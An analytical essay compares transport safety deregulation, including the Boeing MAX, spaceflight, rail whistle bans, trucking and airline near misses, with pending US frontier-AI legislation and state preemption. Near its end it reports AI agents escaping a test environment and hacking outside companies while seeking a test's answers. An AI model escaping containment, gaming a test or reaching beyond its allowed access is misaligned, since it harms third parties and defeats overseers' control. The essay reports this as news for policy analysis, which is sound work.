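The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and the agency itself certified the Alaska aircraft, so delegation of the final check cannot explain this failure. A final inspection is unlikely to catch missing bolts behind a cabin wall. Someone had to see that they were missing while the wall was open, or notice that nobody had recorded the panel's removal.

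The FAA responded by sending more inspectors to Boeing's factories, ordering the company to produce a quality improvement plan, and capping MAX production at 38 a month. It then gradually returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch more of the assembly work. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority for all aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that its checks and Boeing's had produced comparable findings over eight months. By then the production cap had risen to 47 a month (Funk, 2026).

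Alternating weeks made a better test than regulators usually run, because both sides checked aircraft from the same factories at about the same time. The similar findings are good evidence that Boeing's designees were not passing aircraft that the FAA would have rejected. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and its designees may face more pressure once the comparison stops and production rises. The test also could not reveal defects that both sides miss, such as the missing bolts.

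The case for returning the authority therefore depends on whether the FAA actually moves its inspectors to the assembly line. If it does, safety could improve even though Boeing does more of the final checks.

### Spaceflight without passenger rules

Since the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress has barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. Congress wanted companies to gain experience before the government decided what a safe spacecraft should look like. The FAA still licenses launches and protects people on the ground. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and passengers must consent. The FAA can also restrict a design or practice that has caused or nearly caused a serious injury.

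Congress first set the ban to expire in 2012, then moved the date to 2015 and later to 2023. In 2024, after several short extensions, it moved the date to January 1, 2028.

The worst accident came on October 31, 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, while the craft was still passing through the speed of sound, and aerodynamic forces swung the tail out of position. The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites, which built and tested the craft, for failing to protect against a single human error. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived a requirement to analyse such errors without making sure other safeguards were adequate.

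This accident is useful evidence about loosened oversight because the FAA had a rule that addressed the cause of the crash and waived it for the company. An analysis of human error might not have changed the design, but it would have made someone consider what would happen if a pilot unlocked the tail too soon. Virgin Galactic later added a device that prevents early unlocking.

No passenger had died on a licensed flight by the end of 2025, but the flights with people on board numbered only in the dozens. Even 100 flights without a death would be weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 3 percent chance of a fatal accident, the chance of getting through 100 of them would be:

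(1 − 0.03)^100 = 0.048

A clean record over 100 flights would not rule out a risk of nearly 3 percent per flight, which is more than 100,000 times the trunk airlines' fatal accident rate in the early 1980s.

Even so, some people see the law as a model for AI. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, where Kristian Stout works, recommended it to the White House's science office. Its argument is that a rule written too early may be aimed at the wrong problem and hard to undo, while waiting lets regulators learn from real use. In simplified form, waiting is worthwhile if:

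cost of the mistaken rules avoided > harm that early rules would have prevented

The potential harm from space tourism is small because each flight carries a handful of people who have accepted the risk. It would be much larger for a technology that could hurt many people who never agreed to use it. The 2004 law reflected this difference by keeping the rules that protect people on the ground.

ICLE says the policy has produced reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers, and has given the FAA enough data to write good standards. The first claim gives the ban too much credit, because many reusable rockets carry only satellites and other cargo, which passenger rules would not have affected. The second seems doubtful given how few flights there have been. Congress has also extended the learning period each time it was about to expire, which suggests that a temporary ban on rules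 is hard to end once an industry is used to it.

### Relaxed rules that researchers measured

Florida provides a cleaner test of relaxing a safety rule. In 1984 the state let local governments ban train whistles at night at road crossings with gates and flashing lights, and many towns along the Florida East Coast Railway did. The Federal Railroad Administration later studied 511 of these crossings and found that night-time accidents had risen from 39 to 115. During the day, when trains still sounded their whistles, accidents at the same crossings hardly changed.

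In July 1991 the agency ordered the railroad to sound its whistles again at night. Over the next two years, the night-time accident rate fell by 68.6 percent. Together, the two changes bring the rate back to roughly where it began:

2.95 × (1 − 0.686) = 0.93

The whistle ban is much stronger evidence than anything from the MAX or SpaceShipTwo. The daytime accidents show what would probably have happened without the ban. Accidents rose only at night, and the rise disappeared when the whistles returned, a pattern that few other explanations would fit. Every crossing had gates and lights, so the result also shows that a safety rule can matter a great deal even where there is other protection.

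Relaxing a trucking rule seems to have had no such effect. Truck drivers who reach their weekly limit on working hours can start a new week by taking 34 hours off. In July 2013 FMCSA tightened this rule, requiring the break to include two periods between 1 and 5 a.m. and allowing only one restart a week. Trucking companies objected, and in December 2014 Congress suspended both requirements and ordered a study. The Department of Transportation followed 235 drivers and reported in 2017 that the stricter version had no clear benefit for safety, fatigue or health.

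But the study was too small to measure crashes directly. If each of the 235 drivers covered 100,000 miles a year, they would travel about 10 million miles in five months. At 0.7 accidents per million miles, they would have about seven accidents, so the researchers had to rely on near misses and tests of alertness. The effect of the whistle bans was easy to see because they nearly tripled accidents. A 5 percent rise in deaths from large-truck crashes would mean about 270 more deaths a year, but a study this small could not detect it.

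## How far can accident counts be trusted?

Accident counts can reveal a large decline in safety, but a modest decline can go unnoticed for decades when accidents are rare. The study of 235 truck drivers was too small to measure crashes, and fatal airline accidents pose the same problem even across the whole industry. Counts may also reveal a decline too late. Critics of deregulation argued in the 1980s that airlines could grow more dangerous for years before the accident rate rose, and that near misses would give an earlier warning.

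### What "no effect" is worth

Rare, independent events such as fatal airline accidents roughly follow the Poisson distribution. If we expect m accidents on average in some period, the chance of getting exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Suppose we expect 24 fatal accidents in eight years, slightly fewer than large US airlines had at their 1990s rate. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the risk hasn't changed, the chance of 33 or more accidents is 4.7 percent and the chance of 32 or more is nearly 7 percent, so a researcher needs at least 33 to report a significant rise. If the true risk goes up by a quarter, the expected number becomes 30, but the count still falls below 33 about 68 percent of the time, and the test misses the rise.

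A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real effect. The table shows how power changes with the size of the effect.

| True rise in risk | Fatal accidents expected in eight years | Chance that the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.4 | 88% |
| 25% | 30 | 68% |
| 50% | 36 | 29% |
| 100% | 48 | 1% |

These figures are for a test that looks only for a rise. A researcher who tests for a change in either direction needs 35 accidents to conclude that the rate rose, and misses the 25 percent rise four times in five. At three fatal accidents a year, even the test that looks only for a rise would need about 35 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent rise.

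It gets even harder to detect changes in risk from accident counts as flying gets safer. Scheduled US airlines had only two fatal accidents from 2010 to 2021. If a researcher expects two accidents, there must be at least six for the rise to be statistically significant. If the risk doubled, the researcher would miss it nearly 80 percent of the time.

A range is therefore more informative than a finding of "no effect". If 24 accidents had happened when 24 were expected, the data would still be consistent with a true risk anywhere from 36 percent lower to 49 percent higher than expected. *Learning disability and its cure*, a paper on road safety research, calls the unquestioning use of significance tests a "self-inflicted learning disability".

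McKenzie reported in a Cato Institute article that he and William Shughart "made every effort to find any negative safety effect" in airline deaths per passenger mile from 1964 to 1986. But deaths per passenger mile are a weak measure. Deaths vary even more than fatal accidents do, because one crash can account for most of a year's total.

Trend tests on all accidents are much more likely to detect a real change. At about 24 accidents a year, there are some 190 in eight years, and the tests would detect a 25 percent rise about 95 percent of the time. But many of those accidents are turbulence injuries, and the number of these can stay flat while the risk of a crash rises.

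### Pooling 25 studies

Researchers can also gain statistical power by combining studies. In 2006 Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. Elvik's meta-analysis, described in Evans's review for the OECD, included only studies that estimated the size of deregulation's effect on safety. He found 25, of which 11 dealt with roads, 10 with aviation, 2 with railways and 2 with shifts between forms of transport. Eighteen covered the United States.

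Elvik found no apparent effect on air safety and no statistically significant change in road safety. Railways became safer after deregulation, but this finding rested on only two studies, neither of them an experiment, so he noted that deregulation might not have caused the improvement. He concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed transport safety and recommended that governments keep monitoring it.

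The aviation result adds less than ten studies would suggest. All ten covered the United States, so they drew on many of the same accidents. If their errors were independent, the average would have a margin of error about a third as wide as a single study's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the variance would shrink much less:

variance of the average = variance of one study × (1 + 9 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.82 × variance of one study

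The margin of error would then be only about 9 percent narrower. Most of the studies also assumed that accident rates would have followed their old trend without deregulation, and averaging the studies cannot remove an error they share. The road result is stronger because it draws on several countries and on far more frequent accidents.

Evans also describes a 2007 review by Egan and colleagues of how privatisation affected health and safety in any industry. They began with 13,532 possible studies and kept 11. They found no robust evidence that privatisation had increased injuries, but concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

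### The safety margin argument

John Nance and other critics had a reason to distrust even a precise accident rate. They argued that if spending fell, the safety margin airlines had built up before 1978 would keep preventing accidents for a while. They thought the government had also contributed to that margin through airports, air traffic control and collision-avoidance equipment.

A small model shows how long the delay could be. Suppose a tenth of the margin wears out each year:

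next year's margin = 0.9 × this year's margin + new spending

Suppose a safety margin loses a tenth of its value each year and spending adds to it. A margin of 100 then stays constant if spending is 10 a year. If spending drops to 7, the margin falls slowly towards 70. It is still 84 after seven years and goes below 80 only in the eleventh. If accidents become more common only when the margin is under 80, the accident rate looks normal for a decade after the cut. These numbers are invented, but most of the early studies stopped seven to nine years after the 1978 Act, so they could have missed a rise in accidents that came this late.

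The critics pointed to signs that the safety margin was shrinking. According to Moses and Savage, the Flight Safety Foundation, which had no stake in bringing back regulation, reported that pilots had considerably less experience on average than before. Flights had increased by 28 percent, but there were fewer air traffic controllers than before the government fired most of them in 1981 for striking illegally. No major airport had opened since 1973. In a survey by the pilots' union, 40 percent of respondents named congestion and poor air traffic control as their greatest safety concern.

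Near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come dangerously close in flight, seemed to support them. The number reported per departure was 41 percent higher in 1987 than in 1980. John Lauber of the NTSB compared such figures to the leading indicators that economists use to forecast the economy, rather than relying on the unemployment rate alone.

Lower maintenance spending was not always a sign of neglect, because new twin-engine jets needed less maintenance. Two studies looked for harm without counting crashes. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston examined airlines' insurance premiums, and Kip Viscusi examined injuries among airline workers. Neither study found a harmful effect of deregulation. Premiums are a useful check because insurers lose money if they underestimate the danger, but insurers rely on past accidents, so they could be late to notice a shrinking safety margin.

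Moses and Savage, summing up the 1987 conference, wrote that the argument had some logic to it. They thought it could not yet be accepted but should not be rejected either, because there were no reliable counts of near misses to test it against.

### Why near misses are hard to count

Unlike a crash, which leaves wreckage, a near miss is often known only from the people involved, who may have caused it. Governments therefore offer immunity to encourage them to report. In 1987, airline pilots who reported to a system run by NASA got immunity only for their first at-fault incident in any five years, and air traffic controllers got none. A pilot who had already used this immunity had good reason not to report another incident.

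Moses and Savage wanted to make reporting compulsory, with substantial penalties for failing to report, and to extend the duty to private pilots. Penalties work only if someone can discover an unreported near miss. They are a credible threat when radar records the near miss, but when only one crew saw it, they are easy to escape and a promise of immunity is likely to yield more reports. Regulators who rely on companies, including AI companies, to report their own failures face the same choice between penalties and immunity.

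Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety:

reports = near misses × share reported

If near misses fall by 10 percent while the share reported rises from 20 to 30 percent, the number of reports rises by 35 percent, almost as much as the actual increase between 1980 and 1987. Moses and Savage mention critics who thought that media coverage and labour disputes influenced the reports. The starting year matters too, because the rate had fallen 44 percent by 1982 before it began to climb.

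Elvik adds that frequent reporting may be a sign that people take safety seriously, in which case they should have fewer accidents. Evans left incident data out of his railway review for similar reasons. These objections apply mainly to voluntary reports, because a radar record does not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### What happened to the margin

The argument about airlines has not held up well. In the model above, the margin falls to 71 by 2009, close to its floor, but by then the fatal accident rate of large airlines had halved since the 1990s.

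The falling accident rate does not prove that the safety margin never shrank. Competition could have reduced the margin, and either the FAA's tougher enforcement from the mid-1980s or the equipment that now warns pilots of nearby aircraft, which was still in testing in 1987, could have restored it. The critics were wrong about the direction of the accident rate, but they may have been right that further safety measures were needed to keep it falling.

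The government's side of the argument has held up better. Traffic near a crowded airport can outgrow the routes and procedures that keep aircraft apart, and the accident rate will not reflect this until two aircraft collide.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

In the January 2025 collision, the Army helicopter hit the regional jet over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport (DCA). A helicopter route ran along the river beneath the jet's approach. Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave Congress the National Transportation Safety Board's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A helicopter at the route's maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing jet over the east bank, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, after the helicopter's instructor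 had twice told the controller that he could see the jet.

Several systems had recorded close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls |
| Radar data on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
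| FAA's automatic risk-detection system | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |

KBIA (2025), a Missouri public radio station, reported that the last of these totaled 15,214 encounters in 944,179 commercial flights, or one in every 62. In 85 encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

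With counts this large, statistical power is not a problem. At 390 encounters a month, chance typically moves the count by about 20, so a 25 percent rise, or 98 more encounters, would stand out within a single month. An analyst could have seen that the route was dangerous but could not have made a good estimate of how many encounters it takes to produce a collision, because there had been no collisions to compare them with.

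Homendy's account suggests that those who could have acted either lacked the data or did not use them. The FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters. Its automatic system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classed none as a near midair collision, largely because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule. The airline had no access to the radar data.

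The Army had a reporting system but received very few reports. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident, although they told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns. The lack of reports was therefore not evidence of safety. Homendy cites research finding that pilots in general fail to report because it takes effort, they fear the consequences, or they doubt that anything will change.

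Controllers had given the clearest warning. They now have a programme for reporting problems without fear of punishment, which they lacked in 1987, and it received 520 reports related to the airport between 2011 and August 2023. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. Managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

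Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired. A promise of immunity for individual reports apparently did not reassure everyone.

The controllers had singled out this stretch of the route years before the accident, so the danger was visible beforehand. Still, warnings look clearer after an accident, and other busy airports may have had similar figures without a collision. Homendy notes that these airports are hard to compare because there is no standard measure of "too close". The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on recommendations among the causes. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of them.

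The collision is poor evidence that competition made airlines careless, because the jet was properly maintained and its crew was qualified. But the NTSB lists growing traffic, airline scheduling and an unsustainable rate of arrivals among the contributing factors, and found that they had strained the control tower and degraded safety over time. Critics in the 1980s had feared something close to this from congestion.

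## Would looser AI oversight be economic or safety deregulation?

Loosening AI oversight would nearly always be safety deregulation, because the United States has almost no economic regulation of AI to remove. No agency sets prices for AI models or decides how many companies may build them, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines. The rules lawmakers were debating at the end of 2026 deal with risk plans, audits, incident reports and the power to stop a dangerous model. Repealing them would be like cutting back the FAA, which Congress chose not to do in 1978.

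People who want fewer AI rules can reasonably reply that a safety rule can do the same damage as economic regulation if only large companies can afford to obey it, and that separate rules in each of the fifty states could make that happen.

### Sorting the measures

A power to block models is the hardest measure to classify, because it controls what may reach the market. Whether it is economic or safety regulation depends on the grounds for blocking. The CAB could keep an airline off a route because the public did not need another service there, while the FAA refuses to approve an aircraft design if the manufacturer has not shown that it is safe. The American proposals would let the government block a model only for being dangerous, so they are safety regulation.

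California and New York have already enacted laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that apply to developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed and that the more modest ones that became law matched existing industry practice.

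Some members of Congress wanted to block state AI rules without replacing them. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper from the liberal Center for American Progress, reports that House Republican leaders began considering another moratorium on state AI laws in November 2025, after one had already failed. The main federal proposals of 2026 instead combine preemption with new federal duties.

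The table shows which safety rules each measure would add and which it would block or delay. None of the measures would control prices or cap the number of companies.

| Measure | Safety rules it adds | Safety rules it blocks or delays | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | Transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules, varying by state | None | Law in California and New York; passed in Illinois |
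| 2025 moratorium | None | State AI laws | Failed |
| Great American AI Act | Published risk plans for large developers | State laws on AI development, for three years | Draft of June 2026; sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | State rules on the same subjects | Introduced July 23, 2026; not passed |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | State AI laws | No public text by mid-September |
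| Anthropic's bill | Power to block a model through a court | Some state laws | Leaked in October; company rewriting the preemption clause |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | None | The duties themselves | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Evaluations, market restrictions, fines | None | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The European Union loosened some of its AI rules and tightened others within a week. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems took effect on July 27. Six days later, the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August. The postponement is plainly safety deregulation, though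 temporary, and it does not affect the Commission's powers over the most capable models.

### What would replace the state laws

Preempting a state law loosens oversight only if the federal rule that replaces it is weaker or missing. The two main House sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". Aviation partly supports their argument, since one federal agency writes the safety rules for the whole country and flying has become very safe.

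Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". Unlike a floor, a ceiling stops states from adding protections when new dangers appear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance as written.

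The sponsors then narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Trahan's office, this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version.

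In exchange, developers would take on federal duties that grow with their size:

- A company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model it releases, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- If the company also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, it would have to publish a risk plan and pay for an independent audit every year.
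- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. This is safety regulation, but lighter than the FAA's. Boeing needs approval before selling a new design, whereas an AI developer could release a model unless the government showed it was dangerous.

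The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the agency could not extend the rules to them without a new law, and the preemption clause might stop states from filling the gap. The FAA had more freedom in 1978, when it tightened its rules for commuter airlines after years of poor safety.

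Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Outside auditors can find many problems, but Boeing's own employees knew the most about the MAX's software.

Enforcement would also need money. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which now receives $15 million, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). If Congress preempted the state laws without paying for federal staff, AI oversight would resemble the FAA's in the early 1980s, with strict rules and too few inspectors.

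The Senate's version may be tougher. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model, and its developer could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

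Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a bill that safety advocates consider weaker. It would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had called its own wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

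Congress has not passed any of these bills. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. For now, the federal government's only general check on new frontier models is a system of voluntary reviews that President Trump set up by executive order in June.

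### When a safety rule keeps competitors out

Economic regulation did much of its harm by keeping competitors out of the market. The CAB did this deliberately, but a safety rule can do it by accident if complying costs a small company as much as a large one. ICLE argues that state AI laws have this effect because small firms cannot easily absorb the fixed cost of legal review and documentation, which grows with every state that writes its own definitions.

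State lawmakers introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, which could produce a patchwork of rules. A company selling hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California already has to follow three sets of definitions, audits and disclosures. Trucking had a similar problem in 1994, when 41 states still regulated rates, routes and services within their borders and often limited entry, according to FindLaw's *Congress Acts to Preempt Regulation of Intrastate Transportation of Property*.

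AI developers may also find it harder than other companies to avoid a strict state. A pork producer can choose not to sell in California, but a developer cannot practically train a separate model for each state. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download also cannot control where others use it. New York's RAISE Act covers models "deployed" in the state, wherever their developers built them. The strictest state could therefore effectively set the rules for the whole country.

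How much this matters depends on how similar the state rules are:

yearly cost = cost of the first state's rules + (number of other states × extra cost of each)

Suppose the first set of rules costs $5 million a year to follow. A developer that only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion line spends about $333 million a year on AI, and one at the $10 billion line spends about $3.3 billion. The table compares their burdens using invented compliance costs. "Similar" means that each extra state adds a tenth of the first state's cost.

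| Rules to follow | Yearly cost | Share of the smaller developer's AI spending | Share of the larger developer's AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | $5 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Three similar sets | $6 million | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Fifty similar sets | $29.5 million | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Fifty unrelated sets | $250 million | 75% | 7.5% |

Fifty unrelated sets of state rules would ruin smaller developers and merely annoy larger ones, creating a barrier to entry. The frontier AI laws are far from doing that. Only three states have passed them, and if those laws mostly follow industry practice, each should add little cost.

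Rules that copy industry practice could still favour the largest companies, which already follow them, over newcomers, which would have to adopt them. Size thresholds limit this danger. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite of what the CAB did, since its audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion, and a start-up with a small model would have no obligations.

ICLE's objection is stronger against laws without such thresholds. California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish documentation about its training data. Small companies bear the cost of compliance as well as large ones, and the law does more for openness than for preventing accidents. Repealing AB 2013 would reduce safety only slightly, unlike repealing SB 53.

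The best-known cost estimate is for privacy laws, which limits its relevance to AI. ICLE cites a calculation by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Privacy laws apply to the many ordinary businesses that hold customers' data, while the frontier laws cover a handful of AI developers.

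When Congress deregulated trucking, it still accepted one barrier to entry, an insurance requirement that protected the people trucks might hit. By that standard, the objection to fifty sets of state AI rules supports one national set rather than no rules at all.

### Copying the airline clause

ICLE wants Congress to preempt state laws on the "design, development, training, and validation" of AI models, using the Airline Deregulation Act as a template. The Supreme Court has read the Act's ban on state laws "related to a price, route, or service" broadly, so states cannot use indirect rules to influence how airlines operate.

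The proposed clause has the same form as the airline clause but a different subject. The airline clause covers economic matters, while the proposed one covers design, training and validation (the testing of a model), where developers do most of their safety work. The counterparts in aviation are aircraft design, pilot training and flight tests, which the FAA already regulated under federal law in 1978. Congress could remove the states from airline economics without any loss of safety because that compulsory federal system already existed. AI has only voluntary reviews at the federal level, so the proposed clause would leave a gap in safety oversight.

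Congress faced a closer version of the problem in 1994, when it extended the airline wording to trucks in the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act. Because states did much of the work of keeping trucks safe, Congress added an exception preserving "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles", according to the text on OpenJurist, a free legal library. States also kept the power to set insurance minimums and control routes for heavy trucks and hazardous cargo.

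The Supreme Court applied that exception in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery, who was injured in a truck accident, sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, claiming it had negligently hired an unsafe trucking company. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for all nine justices that the safety exception covered his claim, so it could go ahead. NTD's *Supreme Court Rules 9–0 That Man Injured in Truck Accident May Sue* quotes Barrett's explanation that Congress meant to preempt the states' economic authority over trucking without restricting their "traditional state police power over safety".

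The case matters for AI because the Court treated an ordinary injury lawsuit as an exercise of state safety authority. According to the law firm Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the 1994 law would have blocked Montgomery's claim without the exception. A broad AI preemption clause with no explicit exception could block the negligence claims that ICLE itself wants to keep.

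An AI law modeled closely on the 1994 law would leave states' safety authority alone and forbid them to regulate AI companies' prices, services or market entry. It would preempt almost nothing, because no state regulates those things.

ICLE could fairly answer that trucks are a poor comparison, because a state inspects trucks on its own roads, while a state rule on AI training affects a model that people use everywhere. That is a good reason to prefer the aviation approach, in which the federal government alone writes the safety rules, but it also means building the federal safety system first or at the same time. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that than ICLE's proposal does. It also lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, much as states use federal grants to enforce federal truck standards.

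### Does existing law already cover AI?

ICLE defends a thin federal system mainly by arguing that general laws already reach most AI harms, and real cases support this argument. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, acted against DoNotPay, a company that sold its software as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. ICLE would also keep state consumer, civil-rights and injury law. Such laws punish harm however a company causes it, and they do not become outdated when the technology changes.

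These cases involve deception and discrimination, which happen often, leave identifiable victims and usually cause losses that a company can repay. The frontier laws are aimed at rarer and larger harms. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Victims can sue for their injuries only after such an event. The largest developers could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, but a smaller company might go bankrupt and leave the victims with little.

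Under injury law, a victim also has to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A court can order it to hand over documents, but only after someone sues, and only if the documents exist. Disclosure rules create that record in advance through risk plans and incident reports, so removing the rules would weaken the lawsuits that are supposed to replace them.

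ICLE argues that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety". The truck audits partly support this claim, because many of their questions were unrelated to accidents, but Moses and Savage still judged the audits well worth their cost.

In addition to relying on the courts, ICLE would let federal agencies set performance standards for AI in the fields they know, such as medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration and vehicles at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That could work well for a diagnostic tool or a self-driving truck. But a general-purpose model that can help write software, diagnose an illness and design a virus belongs to no single field, and under ICLE's plan no agency would be responsible for checking it before release.

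## Which mechanisms carry over to frontier AI?

Competition puts pressure on safety at AI companies much as critics feared it would at airlines, and the pressure is probably stronger. In transport, safeguards such as inspectors, accident investigations and steadily safer equipment limited the effects of this pressure, but they are weaker or missing in AI.

### Money, computing power and time

Railroads became safer after 1980 largely because they could finally pay to repair their track. Price controls were part of the reason they had been short of money. The leading AI developers have never faced price controls, and a lack of revenue doesn't seem to be their main constraint. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers were using its newest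 model, Astra, so heavily that it needed to save computing capacity for existing subscribers.

Safety work competes with model training for chips. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to a whole training job, a six-week run would take just over seven weeks on the same chips. In a race to release new models, the company may care more about the lost week than the electricity bill.

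Looser rules would save a large AI developer very little, because following one set of rules probably costs it a tiny share of its AI budget. Nothing would oblige it to spend the savings on safety, either. Federal track inspectors pressed the railroads to make repairs, while an AI developer with spare chips could use them to train a bigger model.

Small developers may be different, since the link between profits and accidents was strongest at small airlines. But rules with size thresholds already exempt most small developers, so repealing those rules would not help much there either. The railroad mechanism, the best argument that deregulation can improve safety, does not carry over.

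### Who pays for an AI accident?

A railroad that neglects its track wrecks its own trains, but a trucking company bears less of the harm from its crashes because most of the people killed are in other vehicles. AI developers are closer to the trucking company, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

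The episode did have consequences for OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Members of Congress also demanded action. Customers seem to have been more forgiving, since by September 11 OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. Airline passengers also came back within weeks of a crash.

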